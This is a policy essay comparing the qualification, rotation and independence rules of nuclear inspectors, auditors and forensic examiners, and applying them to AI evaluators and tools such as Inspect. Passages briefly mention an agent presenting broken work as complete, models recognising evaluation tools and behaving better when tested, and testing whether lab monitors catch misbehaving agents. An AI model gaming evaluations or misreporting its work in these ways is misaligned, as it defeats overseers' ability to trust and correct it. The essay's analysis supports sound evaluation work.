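American power reactors come in two main types. In a boiling-water reactor, the water around the fuel boils and its steam drives the turbine. In a pressurised-water reactor, high pressure keeps that water liquid, and its heat makes steam in a second circuit. General Electric built several generations of boiling-water reactors. Westinghouse, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering each built their own versions of the pressurised-water reactor.

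In 1974, the NRC's predecessor began a trial of stationing inspectors at plants. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the NRC adopted the practice in 1977 and had placed only 20 inspectors by the end of 1978. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 sped up the placements, and by 1981 every operating plant had resident inspectors.

To qualify fully, a resident inspector had to take a series of courses on one of the two reactor types. The NRC did not require training on a particular maker's design because it presumed that all reactors of one type were basically alike. But the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Baseline Inspection Program* (2004) reported that the agency's own training experts saw significant differences between makers, and even between models from the same maker. The Inspector General, the agency's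 internal watchdog, warned that inspectors who did not know these differences could miss problems, especially if they had little field experience.

The NRC didn't always match inspectors to the right type of reactor either. At least six worked at plants whose technology did not match their training, and four of these held senior posts. One senior resident at a pressurised-water plant had trained on boiling-water reactors. The watchdog's staff also asked more than 20 residents whether they felt fully qualified for every inspection their job required. Most felt comfortable overall, but nearly half named at least one weak area, such as fire protection or diesel generators. One inspector had asked for expert help with a review in such an area, was told nobody was available, and did the review anyway after recording their discomfort.

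In September 2005, nine months after the audit, the NRC responded by requiring operations inspectors to train on the maker's design within two years of moving to a new reactor type.

### How inspectors qualify and change designs

The current system adds this training to a common core. Under NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025), most inspectors complete basic, general and technical stages, normally within 24 months. The technical stage depends on the inspector's job, such as operations, fire protection or cybersecurity. An operations inspector must also train on the design at her assigned plant. After the basic stage she can do limited work under close supervision, but she can't do the full range of inspections independently until she has finished all three stages.

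Much of what an NRC inspector learns has little to do with any reactor. The NRC's *General Overview of the Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2023) lists four areas of competence: technical expertise, the law and regulatory process, inspection practice, and dealing with people.

At the end, a board of at least three NRC managers and inspectors questions her, usually for about two hours. Her immediate supervisor can't chair the board. Its members describe situations at a plant and ask what she would do, to see whether she can use her knowledge to make the decisions an inspector makes. They ask few purely technical questions. They report the results to headquarters within 30 days, without her name, so that the agency can find gaps in its training.

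Reactor makers and plant owners have no seats on this board, so no supplier decides who passes. But the NRC examines its own staff, and an agency short of inspectors has some reason to be lenient. A newer route for resident inspectors relies more on mentors who watch trainees do real tasks. Trainees then take a practical assessment under pressure in a simulated setting.

An inspector who moves to a plant with an unfamiliar design keeps her general qualification and takes a cross-training course. She should take it as soon as feasible but has up to two years, so she could comply with the rules and still spend more than a quarter of a seven-year posting without training on the plant's design. An inspector who changes specialty also has two years to complete the new requirements. She doesn't repeat training that the two specialties share, and if she is already fully qualified, she doesn't go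 before another board.

NRC's *Maintaining Qualifications* (2025) also requires operations inspectors to complete at least 72 hours of refresher training on reactor technology every three years, including time in a simulator. Inspectors qualified on both boiling-water and pressurised-water reactors need to refresh only one type in each cycle, and a resident inspector at a boiling-water plant takes only the boiling-water course. She may therefore remain qualified on both types even if she hasn't worked on a pressurised-water reactor for years. An AI evaluator certified on two labs' tooling could likewise be out of date on one lab's.

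There is little evidence that any of this makes inspectors find more faults. In 2004 the Inspector General complained that the NRC had no measure of the effectiveness or quality of its basic inspection programme. Without one, the agency couldn't compare inspectors who had trained on a plant's design with those who had not.

The NRC has even struggled to keep track of who has which qualification. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported to Congress that offices collected qualification records in different ways and that many staff relied on personal reminders to complete refresher courses. The Inspector General's earlier reviews had found unqualified people doing work that required specific qualifications. The NRC needs a central register to be sure that inspectors have had the right training before they arrive at a plant.

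### How long an inspector stays at one plant

Cross-training lets an inspector move between plants more freely, and a limit on the length of each posting requires her to move. From 1997 until September 2025, a resident inspector could stay at one plant for no more than seven years. Under the NRC's (2013) rules, an inspector who performed acceptably could still take any number of postings and spend a whole career as a resident.

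The NRC moved inspectors between plants to keep them objective. Its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* describes an objective inspector as "free from both partiality and antagonism" toward a plant and its employees. So an inspector can lose objectivity by becoming either too friendly or too hostile toward the people at a plant, and moving the inspector ends either kind of relationship.

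In 2024 the NRC began allowing exceptions to the seven-year maximum, but another part of its manual still set a strict limit. The Inspector General investigated and warned that inconsistent rules could make inspectors appear to have conflicts of interest. The NRC resolved the inconsistency by dropping the strict rule.

Then the agency's commissioners raised the general limit to ten years because of "continued difficulty" in filling the posts, the agency's secretary told its staff in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025). Residents live near their plants, and one commissioner pointed out in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, 2025) that the old limit made them move at least every seven years. In June 2026, *Change Notice 26-028* (NRC, 2026) extended the ten-year limit to resident inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities.

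The change may do little for staffing. In 2003, 27 of the agency's 74 resident inspector posts were vacant at some point. If every inspector had stayed for the full seven years, the limit would have caused about 11 departures a year, so most of those vacancies probably had other causes, such as promotion. A ten-year limit would have caused about 7. These figures are old and leave out senior residents, but the NRC seems to have given up some rotation for a fairly small gain.

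NRC staff argued that other safeguards would reveal any loss of objectivity. Each resident must spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. A manager should also watch each inspector at work once a year and record the inspector's objectivity in the annual review. But an inspector's habits can be hard to see in one visit, and a week elsewhere is easy to postpone. David Aird, who heads the NRC's reactor assessment branch, reported in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (2026) that the agency rated its measure of residents' experience at other sites red for 2025. He blamed the government shutdown late that year and expected the measure to recover in 2026.

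The commissioners have asked for a later review of the longer limit, but only of its effects on recruitment and retention. The NRC could therefore judge the change a success without checking whether inspectors in their ninth year report fewer problems than those in their third. It could learn more by comparing each resident's findings with those of visiting inspectors at the same plant.

Planned departures also make good handovers easier. In 2003 the NRC began allowing a new resident to start up to 12 months before the old one left, or up to six months for a senior resident. This could have given each newcomer a long apprenticeship at the plant, but residents often left at short notice, and one who had won a promotion might give only two weeks' notice. With a fixed end date, the agency knows years ahead when it will need a successor.

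Rotating AI evaluators between labs could cost less than rotating nuclear inspectors. Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so an evaluator could change labs without moving her family. Adapting the inspectors' reactor-design module would be harder. A reactor stays much the same for decades, so inspectors can usefully spend two years learning about it gradually, but a lab may replace its main model several times in those two years. An evaluator would need training on a new lab's systems before her first report there.

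### Accountants and their firms' software

An accountant's licence is not tied to any particular software. New York passed the first American licensing law in 1896. The profession's national body introduced a uniform examination in 1917, and every state had adopted it by the early 1950s. State boards issue the licence, and candidates take the same examination whichever firm employs them.

The large firms then train their recruits on their own audit platforms. KPMG's is Clara, EY's is Canvas and Deloitte's is Omnia. An auditor who moves from KPMG to EY has to learn where everything is and how the new firm wants her to document her work, but she already knows what counts as good evidence that a customer owes the client money.

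This tie affects how easily she can change employer more than whether she can stand up to a client, because the platform belongs to the audit firm, not to the company under audit. An AI evaluator who tests many labs with her own organisation's harness is in a similar position. But if she can test Northmere only with Northmere's software, the company she is examining also decides how her tools work.

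Computers brought accountants closer to that second position. General Electric began running its payroll on a UNIVAC computer in 1954, and more companies soon moved their accounts onto computers. Auditors who had once read the books themselves now often needed the client's computer to read the records and the client's programmers to explain them.

Many auditors coped by "auditing around the computer". They compared a sample of the documents that went into the machine with the printouts that came out. This method worked with any supplier's equipment and needed no technical training. But it left the program itself unexamined, and a dishonest company could enter false documents or have the computer print whatever the auditor asked to see.

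In the late 1960s, audit firms started to write programs that read clients' files directly. Haskins & Sells, a forerunner of Deloitte, produced one called Auditape. Auditors could use such a program to add up a whole file of accounts or pick a sample from it without relying on the client's programmers, but this made them more dependent on their own firm's tool.

### The computer auditor's certificate

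Auditors in Los Angeles founded the Electronic Data Processing Auditors Association in 1969 to share knowledge about controls in computer systems. It later became ISACA, which now has members around the world.

In 1973 a former employee exposed Equity Funding, a California financial company that had invented tens of thousands of life insurance policies and sold them to other insurers. Its staff used computers to create and manage the false records, and the auditors missed the fraud for years. The case brought computer auditing to a much larger audience and became the standard argument for teaching auditors about computers.

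The argument was weaker than it seemed, because a committee of the American accountants' professional body concluded in 1975 that ordinary audit procedures, properly applied, would probably have exposed the fraud. For example, an auditor could have written to the supposed policyholders. Equity Funding's auditors needed to check more carefully as well as to understand computers, and a technical course would have helped only with the computers.

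The association published its first set of control objectives in 1977. A control objective states what a safeguard has to achieve, but not how. For example, an objective might be that nobody can change a working payroll program without someone else's approval. To test this on a mainframe, the auditor might read the list of people with permission to alter the program's files. On a cloud service, she would test the same objective using different records. The objectives therefore remained useful after the machines of 1977 were scrapped.

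The association created the Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA) qualification in 1978 and held the first examination in 1981, 27 years after General Electric's computerised payroll. Candidates now answer 150 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as planning an audit, managing changes to software and protecting information. They also need five years of relevant work, though education can replace some of it. ISACA earns money from courses and examination fees, so it has a financial interest in the qualification, but it doesn't make the systems its members audit.

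CISA shows that a profession can write an exam that outlasts the equipment in use when it was written. It is harder to tell whether certificate holders find more faults, because better auditors may be more likely to take the exam, and employers who require it may also give their staff more time and better support. A multiple-choice exam can test whether a candidate knows that someone should approve each change to a program, but not whether she will notice that one person has approved 300 changes in an afternoon.

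The general accounting licence has similar limits. American inspectors of audit firms reported that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on some point. The inspectors choose many audits that look risky, so the rate among all audits is probably lower. Still, these shortfalls occurred even though experienced, licensed accountants led the audits and had well-funded platforms and detailed standards to follow.

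The accounting firm EY paid a $100 million penalty in 2022 after the US securities regulator found that dozens of the firm's audit staff had shared or obtained answers to ethics tests required for their licences, and that others had cheated in courses they took to keep their licences. An outside examiner protects a qualification from the supplier's influence but still needs to stop candidates from sharing answers.

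### Digital forensic examiners and tool makers' certificates

Digital forensic examiners recover evidence from computers and phones for courts, police forces and companies. Their ties to suppliers resemble those of some AI evaluators, because the same company may write the tool, teach the course and award the certificate.

Guidance Software released EnCase in 1998. The program makes an exact copy of a disk and lets an examiner search it, including for deleted files. It became a standard tool in police work. The company also created a qualification, the EnCase Certified Examiner (EnCE), which requires a written test and then a practical case. OpenText bought Guidance in 2017 and took over both the software and the qualification.

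EnCE includes a practical case, which makes it more demanding than a multiple-choice test. Holders have shown that they can get evidence out of a disk with EnCase, and employers who use EnCase have good reason to value that. But the company that sets the exam also sells EnCase, so it has little reason to ask candidates when EnCase gives the wrong answer or when a rival's tool would do better.

Other certificates don't depend on one product. The International Association of Computer Investigative Specialists, a nonprofit that police examiners founded in 1990, awards the Certified Forensic Computer Examiner qualification. Candidates first solve practical problems with the help of a coach and later work alone. They have to understand how a disk stores its files, which helps them recognise a tool's mistakes. Many examiners hold both kinds of certificate because they need to know EnCase in detail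 and also work with other tools.

An American forensic examiner can often start with a tool maker's certificate and never take a general one unless her employer requires it. The NRC, by contrast, requires nuclear inspectors to complete the common core before they work independently, and adds the design module to it.

### Testing the tools

Even an examiner who knows a tool well cannot easily tell from a search result that the tool has missed something. In American courts, a 1993 Supreme Court decision added to the pressure for evidence about tools. Federal judges now consider, among other things, whether a scientific method has been tested and how often it goes wrong.

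NIST, the American standards agency, began its Computer Forensics Tool Testing programme around the end of the 1990s. For each kind of tool, its staff write down what the tool should do. A disk copier, for example, should copy every readable part of the disk and report any part it could not read. The staff then prepare disks with known contents, run the tool, compare its output with those contents, and publish the result.

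Testing an examiner's tools can expose faults that nobody would notice in ordinary work. In 2002 NIST reported that a widely used copying program, in the version of Linux it tested, left out the last sector of any disk with an odd number of sectors. The last sector is a tiny part of a disk and usually holds nothing important. But an examiner who swore in court that she had a complete copy would have been wrong, and she would not have learned this from using the program, however experienced she was with it.

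Casey Anthony's 2011 murder trial in Florida showed the damage an untested result could do. Prosecutors told the jury that someone had used the family's computer to visit a web page about chloroform 84 times. The figure came from CacheBack, a program whose designer, John Bradley, testified about the result. Another tool had earlier counted one visit. After testifying, Bradley found that CacheBack had misread the browser's history and the correct number was one. The jury acquitted Anthony of murder.

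The man who wrote CacheBack knew it as well as anyone could, but his expertise did not protect the court from the tool's error. A certificate from his company would not have either. Investigators had a warning in the earlier result, which disagreed with CacheBack's, but they needed to take the disagreement seriously and find out which tool was right.

NIST can't test everything, because tool makers release new versions often and each test covers a fairly narrow job, such as copying a disk or recovering deleted files. It has therefore also published materials that let laboratories run some of the tests themselves. A laboratory that does this can check the exact version on its own machines, but the testing takes time it might have used on cases.

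England relied more on checking laboratories. Its forensic regulator expected digital forensic units to be accredited to an international laboratory standard by October 2017, but many police units missed the deadline. The regulator had no legal power to enforce its standards until Parliament granted it in 2021, and a binding code came into force in October 2023.

### Same evidence, different examiners

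Examiners can disagree even when their tool is sound. Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror tested this in a study published in 2021. They gave 53 digital forensic examiners from eight countries the same copy of a suspect's disk, which contained a known set of relevant traces. Some also received background information that pointed towards guilt or innocence, while others received none.

The background information affected what examiners found. Those who had read something that suggested innocence reported the fewest traces. This is worrying because finding a file looks like the most objective part of the job. Sunde and Dror saw no clear effect on how examiners interpreted the traces they found.

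Examiners given identical information also differed in what they noticed, what they thought it meant and what they concluded, so the background story was only part of the problem. The study was an exercise rather than a real case, and a colleague's review might have caught some of the omissions. But before anyone ran such a test, a police force with one examiner on each case could not see how much depended on which examiner it sent.

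NIST published a larger open exercise in 2022, with prepared data from phones and computers. Participants answered many of its questions correctly but did worse on the harder ones. They were volunteers, and most who signed up did not finish. Weak examiners may well have been less likely to volunteer or more likely to give up, so the results can't give an error rate for the profession.

The Sunde and Dror design is the more useful of the two for AI evaluation. Researchers could give 50 evaluators the same transcripts and tools, and tell some that the model came from a careful lab and others that it came from a careless one. Differences between the groups would measure bias about labs. Differences within each group would show how much the results depend on the evaluator when the model, tools and background story are the same.

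### What the professions built

The three professions ended up with many of the same parts, in different strengths:

| Part | Nuclear inspectors | Accountants and computer auditors | Digital forensic examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared knowledge | Law, inspection practice and reactor basics | Auditing standards and control objectives | How devices store data, and how to preserve evidence |
| Who examines | A board of NRC staff, or an NRC practical assessment | Professional bodies | Tool makers for some certificates, associations for others |
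| Tool validation | A smaller issue, since inspectors mostly observe the plant | Mainly each firm's responsibility | NIST and individual laboratories |
| Supplier-specific training | A course on the plant's reactor design | The firm's platform and the client's systems | EnCE and similar certificates |
| Rotation | Ten years at one plant, with exceptions | Lead partner on a listed American company changes after five years | No general rule |

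The pressure for these parts came from different sources. A reactor accident led the NRC to put resident inspectors at every plant, an insurance fraud made computer auditing respectable, and the courts gave forensic examiners a reason to test their tools. The training rule for reactor designs came about without a disaster. Someone whose job was to criticise the NRC compared inspectors' plant assignments with their training records and published the results. The rule followed within a year, while CISA and England's forensic code took much longer.

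AI evaluation organisations could copy that audit almost immediately, without waiting for anyone to agree on a certificate. They could record which labs' systems each person on each project has worked on, which tools she knows, and when she last used them. They might find that some evaluators reviewing Calder's monitoring have only seen Northmere's. They would then know where a briefing or an experienced partner would help most.

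None of the three professions has routinely checked whether its certificate holders find faults. The forensic studies came closest, because the researchers knew what was on the disk. A practical examination for AI evaluators could use planted flaws in the same way, and test each candidate on models from both a familiar and an unfamiliar developer.

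## Standards, qualifications and shared tools for AI evaluators

Nobody yet needs a licence to evaluate an advanced AI model, and no board examines evaluators the way one examines nuclear inspectors. But by December 2026, evaluators had written their own rules, the European Union and California had begun to decide whose evaluations they would accept, and auditors could take an exam in AI. Most of these rules cover independence or general skill, and none of the main ones requires evaluators to show that they can find faults in more than one lab's systems.

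### Rules that evaluators wrote for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve organisations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, which published its standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and comes with a checklist.

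SecureBio helped to write AEF-1 and has described how it complies. Its staff ask for a version of the model close to the one customers will use, and for another without safety training. If their access was too limited to support a conclusion, they say so in the report. They choose their own methods and control what they write. A developer can have confidential business information redacted, but it can't have a result removed for being unfavorable. SecureBio also discloses the harness, tools and settings it used. Of these practices, this disclosure comes closest to a check on competence, because an informed reader could spot a harness that didn't suit the model.

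AEF-1 is mainly a standard for independence, and it has gaps. Its checklist has a question on whether any evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that someone who has just left the developer, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by contrast, requires authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

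One of the evaluators behind METR's November assessment of Anthropic was talking to the company about a job, but the AEF-1 checklist still recorded "No". METR disclosed the talks, and AEF-1 has a general clause on disclosing conflicts, but no specific question covered them. This gap matters because credit analysts inflated their ratings of companies that later hired them. METR's assessment shows no obvious sign of leniency, since its conclusion that progress had roughly doubled was less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own public wording.

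AEF-1 also bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar the developer's rivals from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. Under AEF-1, Goodfire would have to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds, but it could do the work. Nobody has shown that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Still, an evaluator funded by a rival could be too harsh, and rules against leniency wouldn't address that bias. Bak-Coleman cites the guideline panels of American heart specialists, which let a member with a tie to a competing product join the discussion but not vote.

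It would take almost no effort to ask evaluators who has employed them in the last four years and whether they are currently in job talks, so the shortage of evaluators without past ties is not a good reason to leave the question out.

The AI Evaluator Forum went further in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026). Its signatories want labs to use embedded evaluators that have no other significant business with them. Accenture would probably fail that condition because it also has a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers. The signatories also call for direct communication with company boards and for funding that continues after an unflattering report, which addresses the quasi-rent problem.

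The signatories want each lab to host several organisations with deep technical expertise and to let them publish their disagreements. If a newcomer and an experienced evaluator examined the same system, readers could begin to see how much familiarity matters. But the letter does not include a test of expertise, either at one lab or across several.

### Cooling-off periods, metrics and consortia

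*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), written with contributors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and many other organisations, proposes a more detailed design. Outside auditors would use non-public information to verify labs' safety claims, and would observe cooling-off periods when moving in either direction between a lab and an audit firm.

Suppose an auditor must wait two years after auditing Northmere before working there, and a former Northmere employee must wait two years before auditing it. An auditor who hopes to join Northmere then has less reason to write a favorable report, because she can't take the job until long afterwards. A former employee can audit only other labs during her wait, where her knowledge of Northmere's logs is useless, and by the time she can audit Northmere, it will have replaced many of the systems she knew. The rule therefore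 increases independence but loses some lab-specific skill, and it sends former lab staff to labs where nobody has checked how well they work.

Consortia could help where one organisation lacks the expertise. Brundage and colleagues would let it hire subcontractors or form a team with others. Tomas could design the experiments at Calder while a specialist searched its logs. The team would still depend on the specialist's honesty, so the rules on conflicts of interest should cover subcontractors too.

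They also want auditors to set their own metrics and criteria instead of validating a company's. METR did something similar when it checked Anthropic's speed-up against other developers' models. An auditor needs some experience outside the lab to know which other measures to try.

To control quality, the paper proposes certificates at several levels, with endorsements for specialties, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American body that inspects accounting firms. It also recommends funding independent studies of audit quality, which could show whether certified auditors find more faults than others, something the older professions rarely checked.

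### Whose evaluations governments will accept

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators assess models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one.

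The EU's AI Office is working out which evaluators count as suitable. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where the Office showed 19 organisations a draft system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the subject, have the skills to assess systemic risks, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

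This is one of the few schemes that covers both evaluators' skill at finding faults and their freedom to report them, but much depends on how the Office combines the scores. Suppose one evaluator scores 9 out of 10 for skill and 3 for independence, and another scores 6 for both, so each totals 12. If the scores represent the chances of finding a fault and of reporting it, the first evaluator reveals 27% of faults and the second 36%. Multiplying the scores, or setting a minimum for each, would be better than adding them.

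A demanding standard could also backfire, because the fewer evaluators qualify, the more easily a company can say that it looked for one and found nobody. The Office could limit this by publishing a list of qualified evaluators.

In September 2026, California passed SB 813, which provides for independent organisations to assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, CIO Dive reported. Under the text of SB 813 on GovBuddy, a state agency will designate organisations that have demonstrated expertise in assessing risks and identifying the right metrics and methods. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements. It could ask applicants for examples of faults they found at two different developers.

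Illinois's compulsory audits also begin in 2028, so some auditors may start work before either state has much experience of telling which auditors are good. The August tracker from the law firm Steptoe (2026) lists a Virginia measure on the same kind of organisation.

A registry doesn't change who pays the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues would separate payment from evaluation by collecting money in a fund and allocating it to qualified organisations. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators. Either plan would make it harder for Northmere to punish an evaluator by withholding fees, though it could still restrict the evaluator's access. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, describes outside assessments as something its members use "where appropriate", which leaves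 the decision to the developer.

### Certificates for AI auditors

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) is a standard for firms that certify AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including a year related to AI, and 24 hours of training. Auditors also need at least ten days of auditing or three complete audits within the past five years. Those audits can cover any management system, including ordinary quality control, and someone starting in December 2026 could count audits from early 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

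To protect independence, the standard bars certifiers from advising their clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and from doing those clients' internal audits. Certifiers can still teach public courses that contain only general information. But clients normally choose and pay their certifiers, so certifiers still have an incentive to please them.

The standard requires the certifier to ask, before an audit, which records the client will withhold. If the certifier can't do an adequate audit without them, it must tell the client that the audit can't go ahead. By comparison, Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo report how a refusal of access limited its conclusions.

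An auditor who meets these requirements knows how to examine any lab's procedures but may know little about testing a model. Northmere could hold a valid certificate for its management system while its agent presented broken work as complete.

ISACA, the computer auditors' association, launched its Advanced in AI Audit certificate in 2025 for people who already hold an audit qualification such as CISA. The exam covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and audit tools and techniques. These skills aren't tied to one vendor, so many of them should carry over between labs. But the exam, like CISA's, uses multiple-choice questions, which can't test whether a candidate could get an agent to reveal a hidden behaviour.

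In September 2025, the British government set out a plan to create a profession of AI assurance, its term for measuring and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are. A consortium would begin with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could lead to certification or registration for individuals. The government also considered certifying assurance methods and accrediting firms, but thought it better to start with professional certification, which suits a field whose methods change quickly.

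| Rule | Status | Test of competence | Test of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Voluntary | Disclosure of methods | Yes, with gaps on past and future jobs |
| September 2026 letter | Proposal | Expertise, not defined | Yes, including protection from retaliation |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Proposal | Certificates and specialties | Yes, including cooling-off periods |
| EU evaluator scores | In development | Domain and evaluation skills | Financial, managerial and operational |
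| California's laws | Passed, details due by 2028 | Expertise in risks and methods | Standards for registered auditors |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Published | Experience, training and supervised audits | Ban on consulting for clients |
| ISACA's certificate | Available | Multiple-choice exam | Professional code of ethics |
| British plan | In preparation | Skills framework | Voluntary code of ethics |

Someone who has worked only with Northmere's systems could probably pass every test of competence in the table.

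### How Inspect moves a test between models

Surveys cited by Adan and colleagues found that auditors lack both shared standards and shared tools. Inspect, the framework that AISI released as free software in 2024, partly meets the need for shared tools. METR switched to Inspect from its own platform, and Apollo Research and Epoch AI also use it.

A test in Inspect is called a task, and it combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset contains the questions or jobs. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer, which may be a single prompt or an agent that runs commands for hours. The scorer compares the result with a known answer or passes it to a grading model. The model under test is separate from the task, and the evaluator names it when she starts the run.

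To test Northmere's agent, the evaluator would put her 80 programming jobs in the dataset. Her solver would give the model a command line and a budget, and her scorer would check for concealed failure. To test Calder's model, she would mainly have to change the model's name. If Calder's model did badly, she could change only the solver to see whether it had caused the poor result. She could also swap the grading model to check whether the grader favoured its own company's work.

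Inspect logs the prompts, tool calls and replies, so an evaluator can score a run again without rerunning the model. If each of 400 runs costs $5 and each grading costs 10 cents, regrading the logs with another company's model costs $40, while rerunning and grading everything would cost $2,040. This makes checking for self-preference much more affordable for a small organisation.

Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) named portability as one of four aims for evaluations in the EU, alongside internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. They meant the portability of tests. An evaluator can move a test to Calder in an afternoon but may still misread the results because she doesn't know how Calder's model writes.

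Work inside a lab is much harder to transfer to another lab. Suppose Northmere has a monitor, a program that watches its agents for misconduct. To test it, an evaluator has to run a misbehaving agent within Northmere's systems and see whether anyone receives an alert. Inspect can run the agent, but someone must connect it to Northmere's monitor, and that connection won't work at Calder. Inspect also can't give the evaluator access to a lab's internal logs or show whether tasks like hers were in the training data. A shared tool therefore helps least with work inside a lab. It helps most with tests through an external interface, where experiments already suggest that the choice of harness matters fairly little.

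Making tests realistic also limits how much evaluators can share. AISI, reporting on discussions in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends harnesses like those in real-world applications. A solver that imitates Northmere's product better reflects what Northmere's customers use, but it is less useful for testing Calder. Evaluators could keep one common solver for comparisons and add a lab-specific one for realism.

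### How common formats reduce switching costs

Suppose evaluators use five harnesses and four programs for reading transcripts. If every harness saves its results differently, someone has to write 20 converters before every program can read every result. With a common format, they need only nine pieces of code, one for each harness to write the format and one for each program to read it.

A common format would also reduce the 30 days that Ines needed to change harness. If she spent 12 of those days converting old results and rebuilding her analysis software, the change would take 18 days instead. At two days saved per evaluation, she would recover the time after nine evaluations rather than 15. She would still have to learn the new harness and rerun some old tests.

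A useful format also has to record what each number measures. For example, GPT-5's score of 99.4% on MATH, a large set of competition problems, actually comes from MATH-500, a selection of 500 of those problems. An evaluator who compared it with another model's score on the full set could mistake a difference between the tests for a difference between the models.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for what developers should disclose about tests for chemical and biological dangers, including how they ran the tests and how the results affected their decisions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with that standard. Each report contained useful details that the other two left out, so an outsider couldn't fully compare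 even these three unusually detailed reports.

Some details have to stay secret. According to AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for as much transparency as possible but would withhold dangerous biological data and new ways around safeguards. A shared format can at least record that something has been withheld and who holds it, so another authorised evaluator knows where to ask.

### When everyone uses the same tool

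If evaluators at every lab use the same software, they may all miss the same faults. Suppose three evaluators each miss 20 of 100 faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so on average fewer than one of the 100 faults escapes them all. But if half of each evaluator's misses come from a defect in a shared tool, about ten faults escape all three. Their agreement would then make the model look much safer than it is.

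Models could also learn to recognise a popular evaluation tool. If most outside tests use the same default instructions and tool names, a model might behave better when it sees them. A developer could accidentally cause this by training the model in the same software. Public tasks have a similar weakness, because models may have seen the answers. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks entirely private and regularly checks whether models score differently on them.

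Open, shared tools have more people looking for their defects, and one repair helps everyone who uses them. A mistake in a private harness may last for years. But a popular tool can still have hidden faults, as NIST's disk-copying test showed. Someone has to test Inspect in the same way, with logs that contain known misconduct.

Because Inspect's parts are separate, evaluators can share the software that connects to models and saves results while using different tasks, solvers and grading models. Those last three involve most of the judgement, so varying them should prevent many shared mistakes. A defect in the shared software could still affect every evaluator, and the simplest protection is for one of them to repeat a sample of the test with other software. This takes far less time than having every organisation maintain its own full set of evaluation software.

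### Certificates that lag and experts who are scarce

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, warns in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that a system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today. The warning is about evaluations of models, but an evaluator's certificate can also go out of date. A certificate for passing a test on Northmere's logs might be of little use after a year.

General skills, such as understanding controls and false alarms, last longer than knowledge of particular systems. A certificate could therefore have a lasting core for general skills and separate endorsements for particular systems, which would lapse when those systems changed. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that audit findings should stop being valid when their main assumptions no longer hold.

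The objection that examiners may not know which methods work is harder to answer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) observes that building evaluations that reliably measure what they should remains notoriously difficult. An exam on current methods could reward candidates for repeating the profession's mistakes. Testing candidates on planted flaws avoids much of this problem, because examiners can accept any method that finds the flaws. Examiners can also plant new flaws in newer models, though candidates might still struggle with kinds of fault that no examiner has thought of.

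Charnock and colleagues include rotation among the safeguards an access agreement could contain, but it reduces the work a team can do because experienced evaluators are scarce. Suppose a lab hosts six evaluators and each newcomer works at half speed for three months, losing about six and a half weeks of work. Replacing two people a year would lose 13 of the team's 312 person-weeks, or about 4%. Replacing all six at once would lose an eighth of the year's work.

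A 4% loss seems reasonable in exchange for fresh judgement, and evaluators can recover some of it by dropping tests that matter little. AISI reports that France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to establish first which results are relevant to a decision. Replacing two people at a time also leaves four who can show the newcomers how the lab's logs work.
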